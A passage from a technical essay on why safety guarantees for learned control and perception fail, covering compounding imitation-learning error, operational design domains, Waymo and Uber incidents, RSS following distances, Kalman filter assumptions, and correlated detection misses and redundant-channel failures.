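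This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many misses may still fall in the first week of a lockdown. It also requires the true outcome after each prediction. A grid operator has the actual demand within hours, but a car that overlooks a pedestrian usually gets no such correction, and a robot arm gets it only after dropping a glass. The methods that worked for load forecasting therefore suit systems with quick, reliable feedback and errors that operators can absorb, for example with reserve power plants.

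### Shift that the system causes itself

A distribution shift can come from outside, as with a lockdown, but a learned component in a closed loop can also cause one by acting on its own predictions. The clearest case is imitation learning, in which engineers train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to copy an expert. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings show mostly the middle of the lane. If the policy steers slightly wrong, the car drifts to a position that the recordings hardly cover. The policy is more likely to make another error there, which takes the car further out. The poor results with altered starting poses suggest that robot arms have the same weakness, because an arm that has just made an error is also in a pose that the demonstrations may lack.

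Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step, such as 1 for each step off the road. In the situations that the expert visits, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε. Until its first wrong action, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The probability that its first wrong action comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε. After that nothing is known about its behaviour, and in the worst case it pays the full cost on all T − *t* + 1 steps that are left, counting the current one. Adding up over all steps gives

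ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T + 1)/2

The extra cost can thus grow with the square of the horizon T, and Ross and Bagnell state the bound as εT². If errors had no effect on later inputs, the expected cost would be only εT. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of steps off the road in a 100-step drive would then be 0.1, but it can reach about 5 when errors do affect later inputs. For 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and about 20. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and Bagnell also give an example in which the cost grows quadratically. A low error rate on recorded drives is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will behave when it has control.

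Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on an expert's demonstrations, then let the policy act and record the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat the process. The data then include situations that the policy itself brings about, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them.

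With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is roughly *u*εT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself encounters, T is the horizon, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can correct any slip within a few steps, *u* is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. If a slip can't be corrected, as at the edge of a cliff, *u* is as large as the time remaining and the cost grows quadratically again. In a racing game, ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of training data because the expert's laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy no longer fell off the track.

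DAgger requires letting a half-trained policy drive, which is fine in a game but dangerous on a public road. Experts must also say how they would steer without feeling the car respond. Developers therefore often look for substitutes. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Nvidia engineers mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the centre and labelled their images with steering that would bring the car back on course.

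*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that growth with the horizon is avoidable in some settings. With a suitable training objective, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length of the task, as long as the total penalty for a run stays within a fixed range and the policy does not become harder to learn as tasks get longer. The analysis best fits discrete choices, where a policy can match the expert exactly most of the time. Physical control is usually continuous. A policy that should turn the wheel by 2.00° will turn it by 2.01° or 1.98°, so it is slightly wrong at practically every step, and its performance depends on whether these small errors die out or grow.

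Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the errors of a policy that imitates an expert can grow exponentially, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is exponentially stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance fade quickly by themselves. In some problems of this kind, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the expert's data makes larger errors in operation than on that data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of time steps. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, for example, 1 mm becomes nearly 14 m after 100 steps.

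This happens because the demonstrations show which action the expert takes on the expert's path, but little about how the action should change when the system is slightly off it. A policy can fit the path almost perfectly and still respond to deviations with the wrong strength or in the wrong direction, which can make a stable system unstable. The theorem applies to every method that learns from expert data alone, so a better training algorithm of the same type would not avoid this failure. However, the theorem concerns the hardest problems in a class and does not imply that a particular robot will behave this way.

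Simchowitz and colleagues also note that the impossibility does not cover policies that are non-smooth, that depend on the past as well as the current state, or whose randomness varies strongly with the state. This may help to explain why robotics developers already favoured diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise, and action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions before taking a new observation. While a stable system carries out a chunk, small deviations have time to fade before the policy can react wrongly to them. However, the policy also reacts more slowly to real changes in the scene. Another way around the impossibility is to spread the demonstrations more widely around the ideal path, but the expert then has to record the small deviations and recoveries that a skilled operator normally avoids.

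## The assumption that the environment fits a fixed description

The braking car stops in time only if the road allows a deceleration above 5 m/s² and the obstacle stays where it is. Engineers write such conditions into the operational design domain. The engineering association SAE International defines this domain in its standard J3016 as the conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A later international standard, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, fixed structures), environmental conditions (weather, light) and dynamic elements (mainly traffic).

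Early descriptions of the operating domain were short. In 2018 California gave Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, its first permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with limits of up to 65 mph, by day and night, and the cars could handle fog and light rain. Companies now negotiate the domain with regulators. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asks the state to accept a new passenger safety plan because the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025.

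### The closed-world assumption

In 1978 the logician Raymond Reiter described what he called the closed-world assumption, a rule that treats anything a database does not list as false. People read railway timetables this way. If the timetable lists no train for 14:10, they conclude that none runs then.

Engineers make a similar assumption when they rely on an operational design domain. Let a(*e*) denote the values of the listed attributes in an environment *e*, such as "freeway, 65 mph, dry, daylight", and let D be the set of permitted combinations. The engineers have analysed or tested some environments whose values are in D and want to conclude that the guarantee G holds in every such environment, which requires two conditions.

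- **Completeness.** If a(*e*) = a(*e′*), then G holds in *e* exactly when it holds in *e′*. Nothing outside the list makes a difference to safety.
- **Detectability.** Whenever a(*e*) is not in D, the system finds this out early enough to respond safely.

The conditions can fail separately. Two stretches of dry freeway in daylight may match on all four attributes even though one has a mattress in the middle lane, which means the list is incomplete. Or the list may correctly exclude ice, but the car cannot detect ice until its wheels slip.

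Engineers can also decide whether to handle conditions nobody thought of by permitting everything they have not excluded or by permitting only what they have listed. The stricter rule is hard to apply on the road, although it looks safer. A car must recognise when an object is of no listed kind, but a learned classifier normally assigns every object to one of the classes it knows.

### How this differs from distribution shift

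Suppose a company's description of the environment permits light rain. It rained on 2% of the training drives, and the company then opens a service in a city where it rains on 40% of days. The statistics of the inputs have changed greatly, so error rates measured on the old drives no longer apply. But the description still holds, because nothing outside it has appeared.

Suppose the statistics stay the same except that once in every million miles the car meets something of a kind that the description leaves out. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is then about one in a million per mile. A conformal interval that covered the truth 95% of the time would still cover it at least 94.9999% of the time, so the premise about the training data is true for practical purposes. But the description of the environment is still incomplete, which makes that premise false,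 and a fleet that drives four million miles a week will meet something outside the description about four times a week.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the description is complete. Rare situations that the description leaves out hardly change the average, but engineers haven't analysed how the car will respond to them.

### Maps

Engineers prepare high-definition maps of lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic-light positions for robotaxis, so that the cars don't have to work out the layout of every junction from their cameras. The engineers assume that the road still looks as it did when they mapped it, apart from things that move. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes sudden changes in the roadway as particularly difficult for these vehicles, because the map then no longer matches the sensor data.

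A map can also be incomplete from the start. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car drove into a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. The pole stood at road level with no kerb around it. Waymo's June 2024 recall filing, which covered 672 vehicles, listed conditions that had to coincide for such a crash: a pole stood within the road and in the car's path, the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the driving surface, and the software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. Either a hard edge on the map or a correct score would have kept the car away from the pole, and Waymo fixed both the map and the scoring.

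### Physical conditions

In physical control, the description includes friction, wind, light and the ground. NASA's Ingenuity, a small helicopter on Mars, eventually flew over ground that did not fit its description. Its navigation system estimated speed by tracking visible features on the ground with a downward-looking camera. The designers had specified up to five demonstration flights over flat terrain with plenty of texture, such as pebbles, but Ingenuity made 72 flights. The 71st ended early, in an emergency landing over steep, nearly featureless ripples of sand. The last, in January 2024, was planned as a short hop over the same sand to establish where the helicopter was. Investigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded that the camera probably had too little to follow, so the helicopter touched down with too much sideways speed and its rotor blades broke. Dozens of successful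 flights over pebbly ground had been poor evidence that the system would work over bare sand.

A system can also detect a hazard and still respond to it unsafely. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's filing with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), records that the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The current swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop after detecting such a flood.

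So the car detected the condition but responded to it wrongly. Waymo doesn't explain why in the filing or identify which parts of the system are learned. The software may have treated deep water like a large puddle, which only requires a lower speed. Stopping on a fast road is also risky because of the traffic behind.

Slowing is the wrong response to deep water because the water lifts the car and reduces its grip, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a watertight car has a mass of 2,000 kg and an underside of 8 m². For every 10 cm that the water rises above the underside, the car displaces another 0.8 m³ and the water supports another 800 kg, so the car floats at 25 cm. At 20 cm, the tyres carry only a fifth of the weight, so a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet road drops to about 0.8 m/s². Entering slowly with a plan to brake if conditions worsen therefore relies on grip that the car loses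 as the water gets deeper.

### The behaviour of other road users

A car cannot use physical laws to predict what the driver in front will do. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS derives safe distances from bounds on what other drivers may do, rather than from predictions about them.

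Their best-known formula gives the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead. The rear car drives at speed *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*_f. The front car may brake at up to *b*_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at up to *a*, and afterwards it brakes at no less than *b*_min. The gap must be at least

d = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max)

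or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

Let both cars drive at 15 m/s, and give the rear car the delay and brakes of the example car, so that ρ = 0.5 s and *b*_min = 6 m/s². Let *a* = 2 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 16²/12 − 15²/16 = 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 − 14.06 ≈ 15.0 m

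The proof is sound for those numbers. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once. The last term then drops to nearly zero, and the rear car needs about 29 m, more than it has.

The formula also has a mathematical limit, because it compares only the positions where the two cars come to rest and can miss a collision while they are braking. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, extended it to cover such collisions, which can happen when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s, the front car brakes at 6 m/s², and the rear car continues at constant speed for half a second before braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a gap of 2.81 m, which is just enough if only the resting positions are compared. But two seconds after the front car starts to brake, the rear car would have gained 3.00 m on it, so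 the two would already have collided.

Aviation relied on bounded behaviour long before robotaxis did. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, tells one of two converging crews to climb and the other to descend. Its designers assume that pilots begin to respond to a first instruction within about five seconds and accelerate at about a quarter of gravity. They originally also assumed that pilots would obey. Over Überlingen in Germany on 1 July 2002, TCAS told the crew of a Tupolev to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The Tupolev crew descended, and so did the crew of a Boeing 757, who were following their own TCAS instruction. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. A later version of the software can reverse its instructions when one aircraft fails to comply.

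IEEE 2846-2022 lists the assumptions that an automated vehicle's safety model must contain about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of common driving situations. Developers must assume limits on how hard a car ahead may brake, how fast a vehicle alongside may move sideways, and how fast pedestrians may move. Where the view is blocked, they must consider who might emerge. The standard does not fix the values, so two companies can both comply while one assumes a braking limit of 6 m/s² and the other 9 m/s².

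Leaving the numbers open avoids the main difficulty with such models, which is that no choice of numbers is satisfactory. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the values above give a gap of about 39 m. If a cautious engineer allows for a wet road under the rear car (*b*_min = 4 m/s²) and excellent brakes on the front car (*b*_max = 10 m/s²), the gap grows to about 90 m, or three seconds of driving. If every car kept that gap, a lane would carry about 1,130 cars an hour instead of 2,450. On a busy freeway, other drivers would also keep moving into the gap, and the cautious car would have to drop back each time.

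Pedestrians are a harder case because someone standing a metre from the lane who can run at 3 m/s could reach it in a third of a second, less than the car's own delay of half a second. If the engineers assume that pedestrians may do anything physically possible, the car cannot pass a person on the pavement at any useful speed. Under a milder assumption it can drive, but sooner or later somebody will break that assumption by running out. For braking, Koopman and colleagues similarly conclude that allowing for the worst variation severely restricts the vehicle, and that in some situations no gap it can keep guarantees safety.

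Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this. They guarantee only that a car following their rules will not *cause* a crash, not that it will never be in one. If a driver exceeds the assumed bound, the blame lies with that driver. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, and people accept a similar risk when they drive past a bus stop at 50 km/h. But choosing the bounds then means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and measurements of how people brake and walk can only inform that decision.

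### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk and a pickup facing backwards

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact. The car was travelling at about 43 mph (19 m/s), so it was more than 100 m away. With the example car's delay and brakes, it could have stopped in about 40 m.

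The software classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated someone who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object. The investigators found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The software detected that she was in the car's path only 1.2 s before the impact, too late to avoid her by braking. A one-second delay that Uber had added to suppress false alarms then used up most of the remaining time. The board named the inattention of the safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's risk assessment.

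In van Lamsweerde's terms, "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" is an expectation, a statement of what people ought to do, but the designers used it as a description of what people actually do. Allowing for unusual walking speeds would not have helped, because Herzberg was walking at an ordinary speed. The model did not include people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber later told the investigators that, in a simulation of the same encounter, revised software classified her correctly at 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That is plausible, but it was the company's own simulation of a crash it had already studied.

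The towed pickup was a much stranger object. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was injured. Waymo said in February 2024 that its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the truck and the pickup were persistently oriented in different directions. It recalled the software on 444 vehicles. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists this recall and the one over the pole among several that Waymo has issued in two years.

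The likely error was an assumption that vehicles travel roughly in the direction they face or reverse under their own power, which is true of nearly every vehicle on the road. This is an interpretation, but nothing in Waymo's explanation suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup.

The second collision also matters because two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake. A single unlisted object can therefore cause a crash with every such car that encounters it. When a human driver misjudges an odd sight, the next driver may well judge it correctly.

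### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. The account of events up to June comes from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from Rivers's summary of the November recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and the date of the November change of domain comes from Infobae.

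| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more entries of the same kind in Phoenix; Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
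| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the domain to reduce exposure to freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
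| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In the June filing, Waymo attributes the defect to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car did not recognise the zone, it had left its domain without detecting that it had. If it recognised the zone but ranked it below another hazard, such as a vehicle merging from the side, then detection worked and the car still drove in, much as in the San Antonio flood. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that there were signs and flashing lights and that the car sped up.

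The June remedy addressed both explanations. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and let remote staff help a car that had entered one. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that freeway rides resumed for Bay Area passengers around the end of July.

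The autumn entries show that the remedy was not sufficient, though it may have had some effect. Nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it. The November recall covers two generations of the driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the older one. On 5 November three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, presumably three of the eight incidents. The DMV stressed that this happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present in the closed lanes (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

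Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents. Its general record is also good. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) notes that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a car that drives through a work zone and hits nobody still adds to Waymo's crash-free miles, even though its safety at that moment depended on where the workers happened to be standing.

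The DMV based its ban on one other incident, which did not involve construction. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so somebody can clear the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. No sign or lane marking indicates a traffic break, and while it lasts, the posted speed limit and the open lane ahead are misleading.

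Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times. A human driver assumes that an order to stop still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer. A description of the environment that contains only what is currently visible cannot represent that order. Waymo had completed the software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

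### Narrowing the permitted domain as a repair

When the environment doesn't fit the description, a company can improve the system or permit it to operate in fewer conditions. The second option is quick, and it is logically sound because a guarantee is easier to achieve when it has to cover fewer environments. But the car, or someone monitoring it, still has to detect when conditions are no longer permitted, and permitting fewer conditions doesn't make that easier.

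Some boundaries are easy to find. Whether a road is a freeway is fixed and marked on the map, so every car in the fleet can follow a "no freeways" rule. Waymo used this kind of fix when it suspended all freeway rides. The suspension should keep its cars from entering closed freeway lanes for as long as it lasts, but it also removes all freeway service in five metropolitan areas.

Flooding has no fixed boundary. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to further restrict driving when faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. A month later, on 20 May, a sudden downpour in Atlanta trapped one of its cars. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the water rose before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before Waymo's internal triggers took effect. A journalist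 riding in another car got stuck three times on one trip. Her newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but got no answer, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Weather forecasts are only a proxy for water on the road, and they don't always match it.

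Waymo then paused service in six southern cities. NHTSA had reminded the company that it still owed a description of the final remedy. On 18 November Waymo tracked a storm approaching San Francisco and reduced its fleet in advance, but at least two cars were still blocked or disabled on flooded streets before it paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later, with storms and very high tides forecast, it closed the entire Bay Area service beforehand, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The excluded region had grown from certain faster roads at certain times to a whole metropolitan area. This is to be expected when a company cannot locate the dangerous condition precisely, because it must either exclude too little or give up a great deal of safe driving.

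Lane closures, like floods, are not fully predictable. Highway agencies plan and announce many of them, but crews also start late, move cones and respond to accidents. A list of closures can reduce how often cars encounter one, which was the stated aim of the change on 6 November, but three days later three cars drove through coned-off sections.

The numbers are too small to show that the narrowing made no difference. There were eight incidents in the 37 days up to 6 November, about one every four or five days, so three in a single day looks like an increase. But the entries come in clusters (five on one day in April, seven on one day in May, three on 5 November), probably because several cars with the same software meet the same closure. Three entries in a day may therefore reflect a single closure that was missing from the list. They do show that the cars still depended on recognising closures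 by themselves, which the narrowing was supposed to make less important.

Outside information could make the boundary easier to find. Sierra Daily News reports that new California rules let local emergency officials send companies an electronic order to keep vehicles out of an area. Cars already inside must leave. The order marks the emergency area on a map, but only after an official has had time to draw it.

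Authorities can also direct a vehicle outside its domain. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for rules on heavy trucks anticipates that police may send an automated truck on a detour outside its normal route. Hogan raises the same problem for robotaxis, which might have to choose between disobeying an officer and entering a freeway they aren't allowed to use. A car that correctly detects that it is outside its domain must still respond, and it may do so by stopping in the road, as many Waymo cars did when San Francisco lost power in 2025.

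California has not accepted a narrower domain as a permanent solution for freeways. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

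## The assumption that learned perception errs like an ordinary sensor

The braking car stops in time if its detector overestimates the distance by less than 3.75 m, so its designers need to know how large the detector's errors can get. Control engineers have standard assumptions about the errors of ordinary sensors such as barometers. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that designers often apply the same assumptions to learned perception, usually without stating them.

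### Two ways to describe a sensor's errors

A sensor reading can be written as *z* = *x* + *v*, where *x* is the true value and *v* is the error. Engineers may assume a bound, |*v*| ≤ ε, and add ε to the safety margin. With ε = 20 mm, for example, the Crazyflie drone has to hold a reading of 220 mm to stay 200 mm from the wall. A bound is convenient because the margin is enough whatever pattern the errors follow, even if they all have the same sign or are all as large as the bound allows.

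Engineers may instead assume that the errors are random, with an average of zero and a known variance, and that they don't depend on each other or on the scene. This allows much smaller margins because the errors average out.

Learned perception can miss an object entirely. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) suggests treating the perceived distance to an undetected object as infinite. No finite error bound ε covers such an error, and averaging repeated measurements can't remove it.

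### Where a Kalman filter uses each condition

A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a new reading and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. Suppose it estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle. The prediction is *x*⁻ with error variance P, and the reading is *z* with error variance R. The filter calculates

K = P/(P + R), *x*⁺ = *x*⁻ + K(*z* − *x*⁻), P⁺ = (1 − K)P

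If the prediction is 30 m, the reading is 32 m and both variances are 4 m², then K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 31 m, with a variance of 2 m². These steps rely on four conditions.

- **Zero average error.** Each correction pulls the estimate towards the reading. If the readings are 2 m too long on average, the estimate ends up about 2 m too long as well.
- **Known variance.** R determines the weight K. If the true variance is larger than R, the filter gives the reading too much weight and calculates too small a value for P⁺.
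- **Independence over time.** The formula for K has no term for a correlation between the error of the prediction and the error of the reading. But the prediction already contains earlier readings, so the two are correlated if errors persist.
- **Independence from the scene.** Engineers usually choose R in advance. An R that is right on average may be far too small for a black lorry at dusk.

In *SoK*, a survey of faults in cyber-physical systems, Bulusu (2025) adds that Kalman filters assume specific noise distributions and that real noise is rarely Gaussian (bell-shaped). The Gaussian assumption matters less than the other conditions, because if those hold, the filter is still the best linear estimator and P⁺ is still the correct variance. Without Gaussian noise, however, P⁺ no longer determines how probable a very large error is.

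Errors that persist from one reading to the next do more damage, because averaging doesn't reduce them. Suppose a camera takes 30 distance readings, each with a standard deviation of 2 m, and a filter corrects them for the car's motion and averages them. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 2/√30 ≈ 0.37 m. If half of the variance instead comes from something that stays the same during the whole approach, such as the obstacle's unusual shape, the true standard deviation is √(4 × (0.5 + 0.5/30)) ≈ 1.44 m, but a filter that assumes independence still calculates 0.37 m. An overestimate of 3.75 m is then 2.6 true standard deviations, which happens on about one approach in 220 if the errors are Gaussian. By the filter's calculation it is ten standard deviations, which would make it practically impossible.

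Engineers can increase the measurement noise covariance R or add the persistent error to the unknowns that the filter estimates. However, they need to know roughly how large the persistent error is, and a single camera cannot distinguish a constant offset from an obstacle that really is farther away.

### Misses that come in runs

A detector's errors persist because consecutive images are nearly identical. If a network misses a grey trailer against a grey sky in one image, it is likely to miss it again in the next, a thirtieth of a second later.

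Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, that probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066, more than 6,500 times as high. In the second case, the average run of misses lasts ten images, or a third of a second at 30 images per second.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) models missed detections using a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". Its simulated driving experiments vary both the long-run share of misses and their average duration, up to 10 seconds, because the share alone does not determine how long an object stays undetected.

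The difference grows as runs of misses get longer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker, software that links detections over time, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and another five misses lead to a crash. The table gives the probability that every image in a given run is a miss, under three explanations of the same 10% miss rate.

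| Why 10% of images are misses | 5 in a row | 14 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Each image is an independent draw | 0.00001 | 0.00000000000001 |
| A miss leads to another with probability 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| The detector always misses one object in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three detectors would score 90% on a test that grades each image separately. To tell them apart, engineers have to follow objects through video and record how long each one stays undetected. The tracker is very effective in the first case because it bridges isolated gaps, but in the last case it never receives a detection to carry forward.

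A detector can start an approach with high confidence and still have a run of misses later. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports two drives on a real road, at 10 and 25 mph, towards a stop sign that a person partly blocked. In the slower drive, the detector's confidence started high but then fell, and its detections became inconsistent, which led to an unsafe condition. Two drives are too few to show how often this happens, but their results agree with the paper's much larger set of simulations.

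### Which errors lead to crashes

A raw miss rate overstates the danger of perception errors, because most of them are harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) graded errors by their physical consequences, such as how hard a car would have to brake because it had missed an object. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The result depends on those thresholds, and Kaul and colleagues do not offer their metrics as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

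Failures to detect objects are the perception errors to worry about most. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserted different kinds of perception errors into simulated driving and found that missed detections and blind regions raised the odds of a bad outcome the most.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds a safety argument from sequences of errors. It pairs a driving situation with the error sequences that would cause a crash in it. For instance, a car waiting to turn left may pull out if its detector misses an oncoming vehicle over several images. Engineers can define such a pattern precisely, for example as a miss within 20 m in at least 30% of the images of a drive, and then estimate how often it occurs. This avoids mistaking a 90% detection rate per image for a measure of safety.

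Getting from perception errors to a crash rate usually requires another independence assumption. Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, calculate the rate of collisions as

λ = λ₁*p*₁ + λ₂*p*₂

Here λ₁ is the rate of errors that overstate a risk, such as false alarms, and λ₂ is the rate of errors that understate one, such as misses. Each *p* is the probability of being in a situation where the corresponding type of error would cause a collision. They conclude from recordings of German motorways that limiting collisions to one per million hours requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵.

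Multiplying the miss rate by the probability that the situation is dangerous is correct only if misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Fog can break this condition because it obscures the camera's view and makes traffic stop unexpectedly. Suppose it is foggy 5% of the time. In clear weather there is one miss per 1,000 hours and a 10% chance that the situation is dangerous, while in fog there are 20 misses per 1,000 hours and a 40% chance. Multiplying the overall averages gives about 0.22 collisions per 1,000 hours, but the true rate is about 0.50. Oboril and colleagues let engineers split the calculation by speed and driving conditions, so that misses and danger have to be independent only within each group. The engineers then need enough data on misses in fog.

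### Whether redundant channels fail independently

Engineers usually compensate for an unreliable part by adding a second one. If two channels each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million.

In "An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming" (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 programs from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Different programmers had made mistakes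 in the same difficult parts of the problem.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier why this can happen even if the programmers never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

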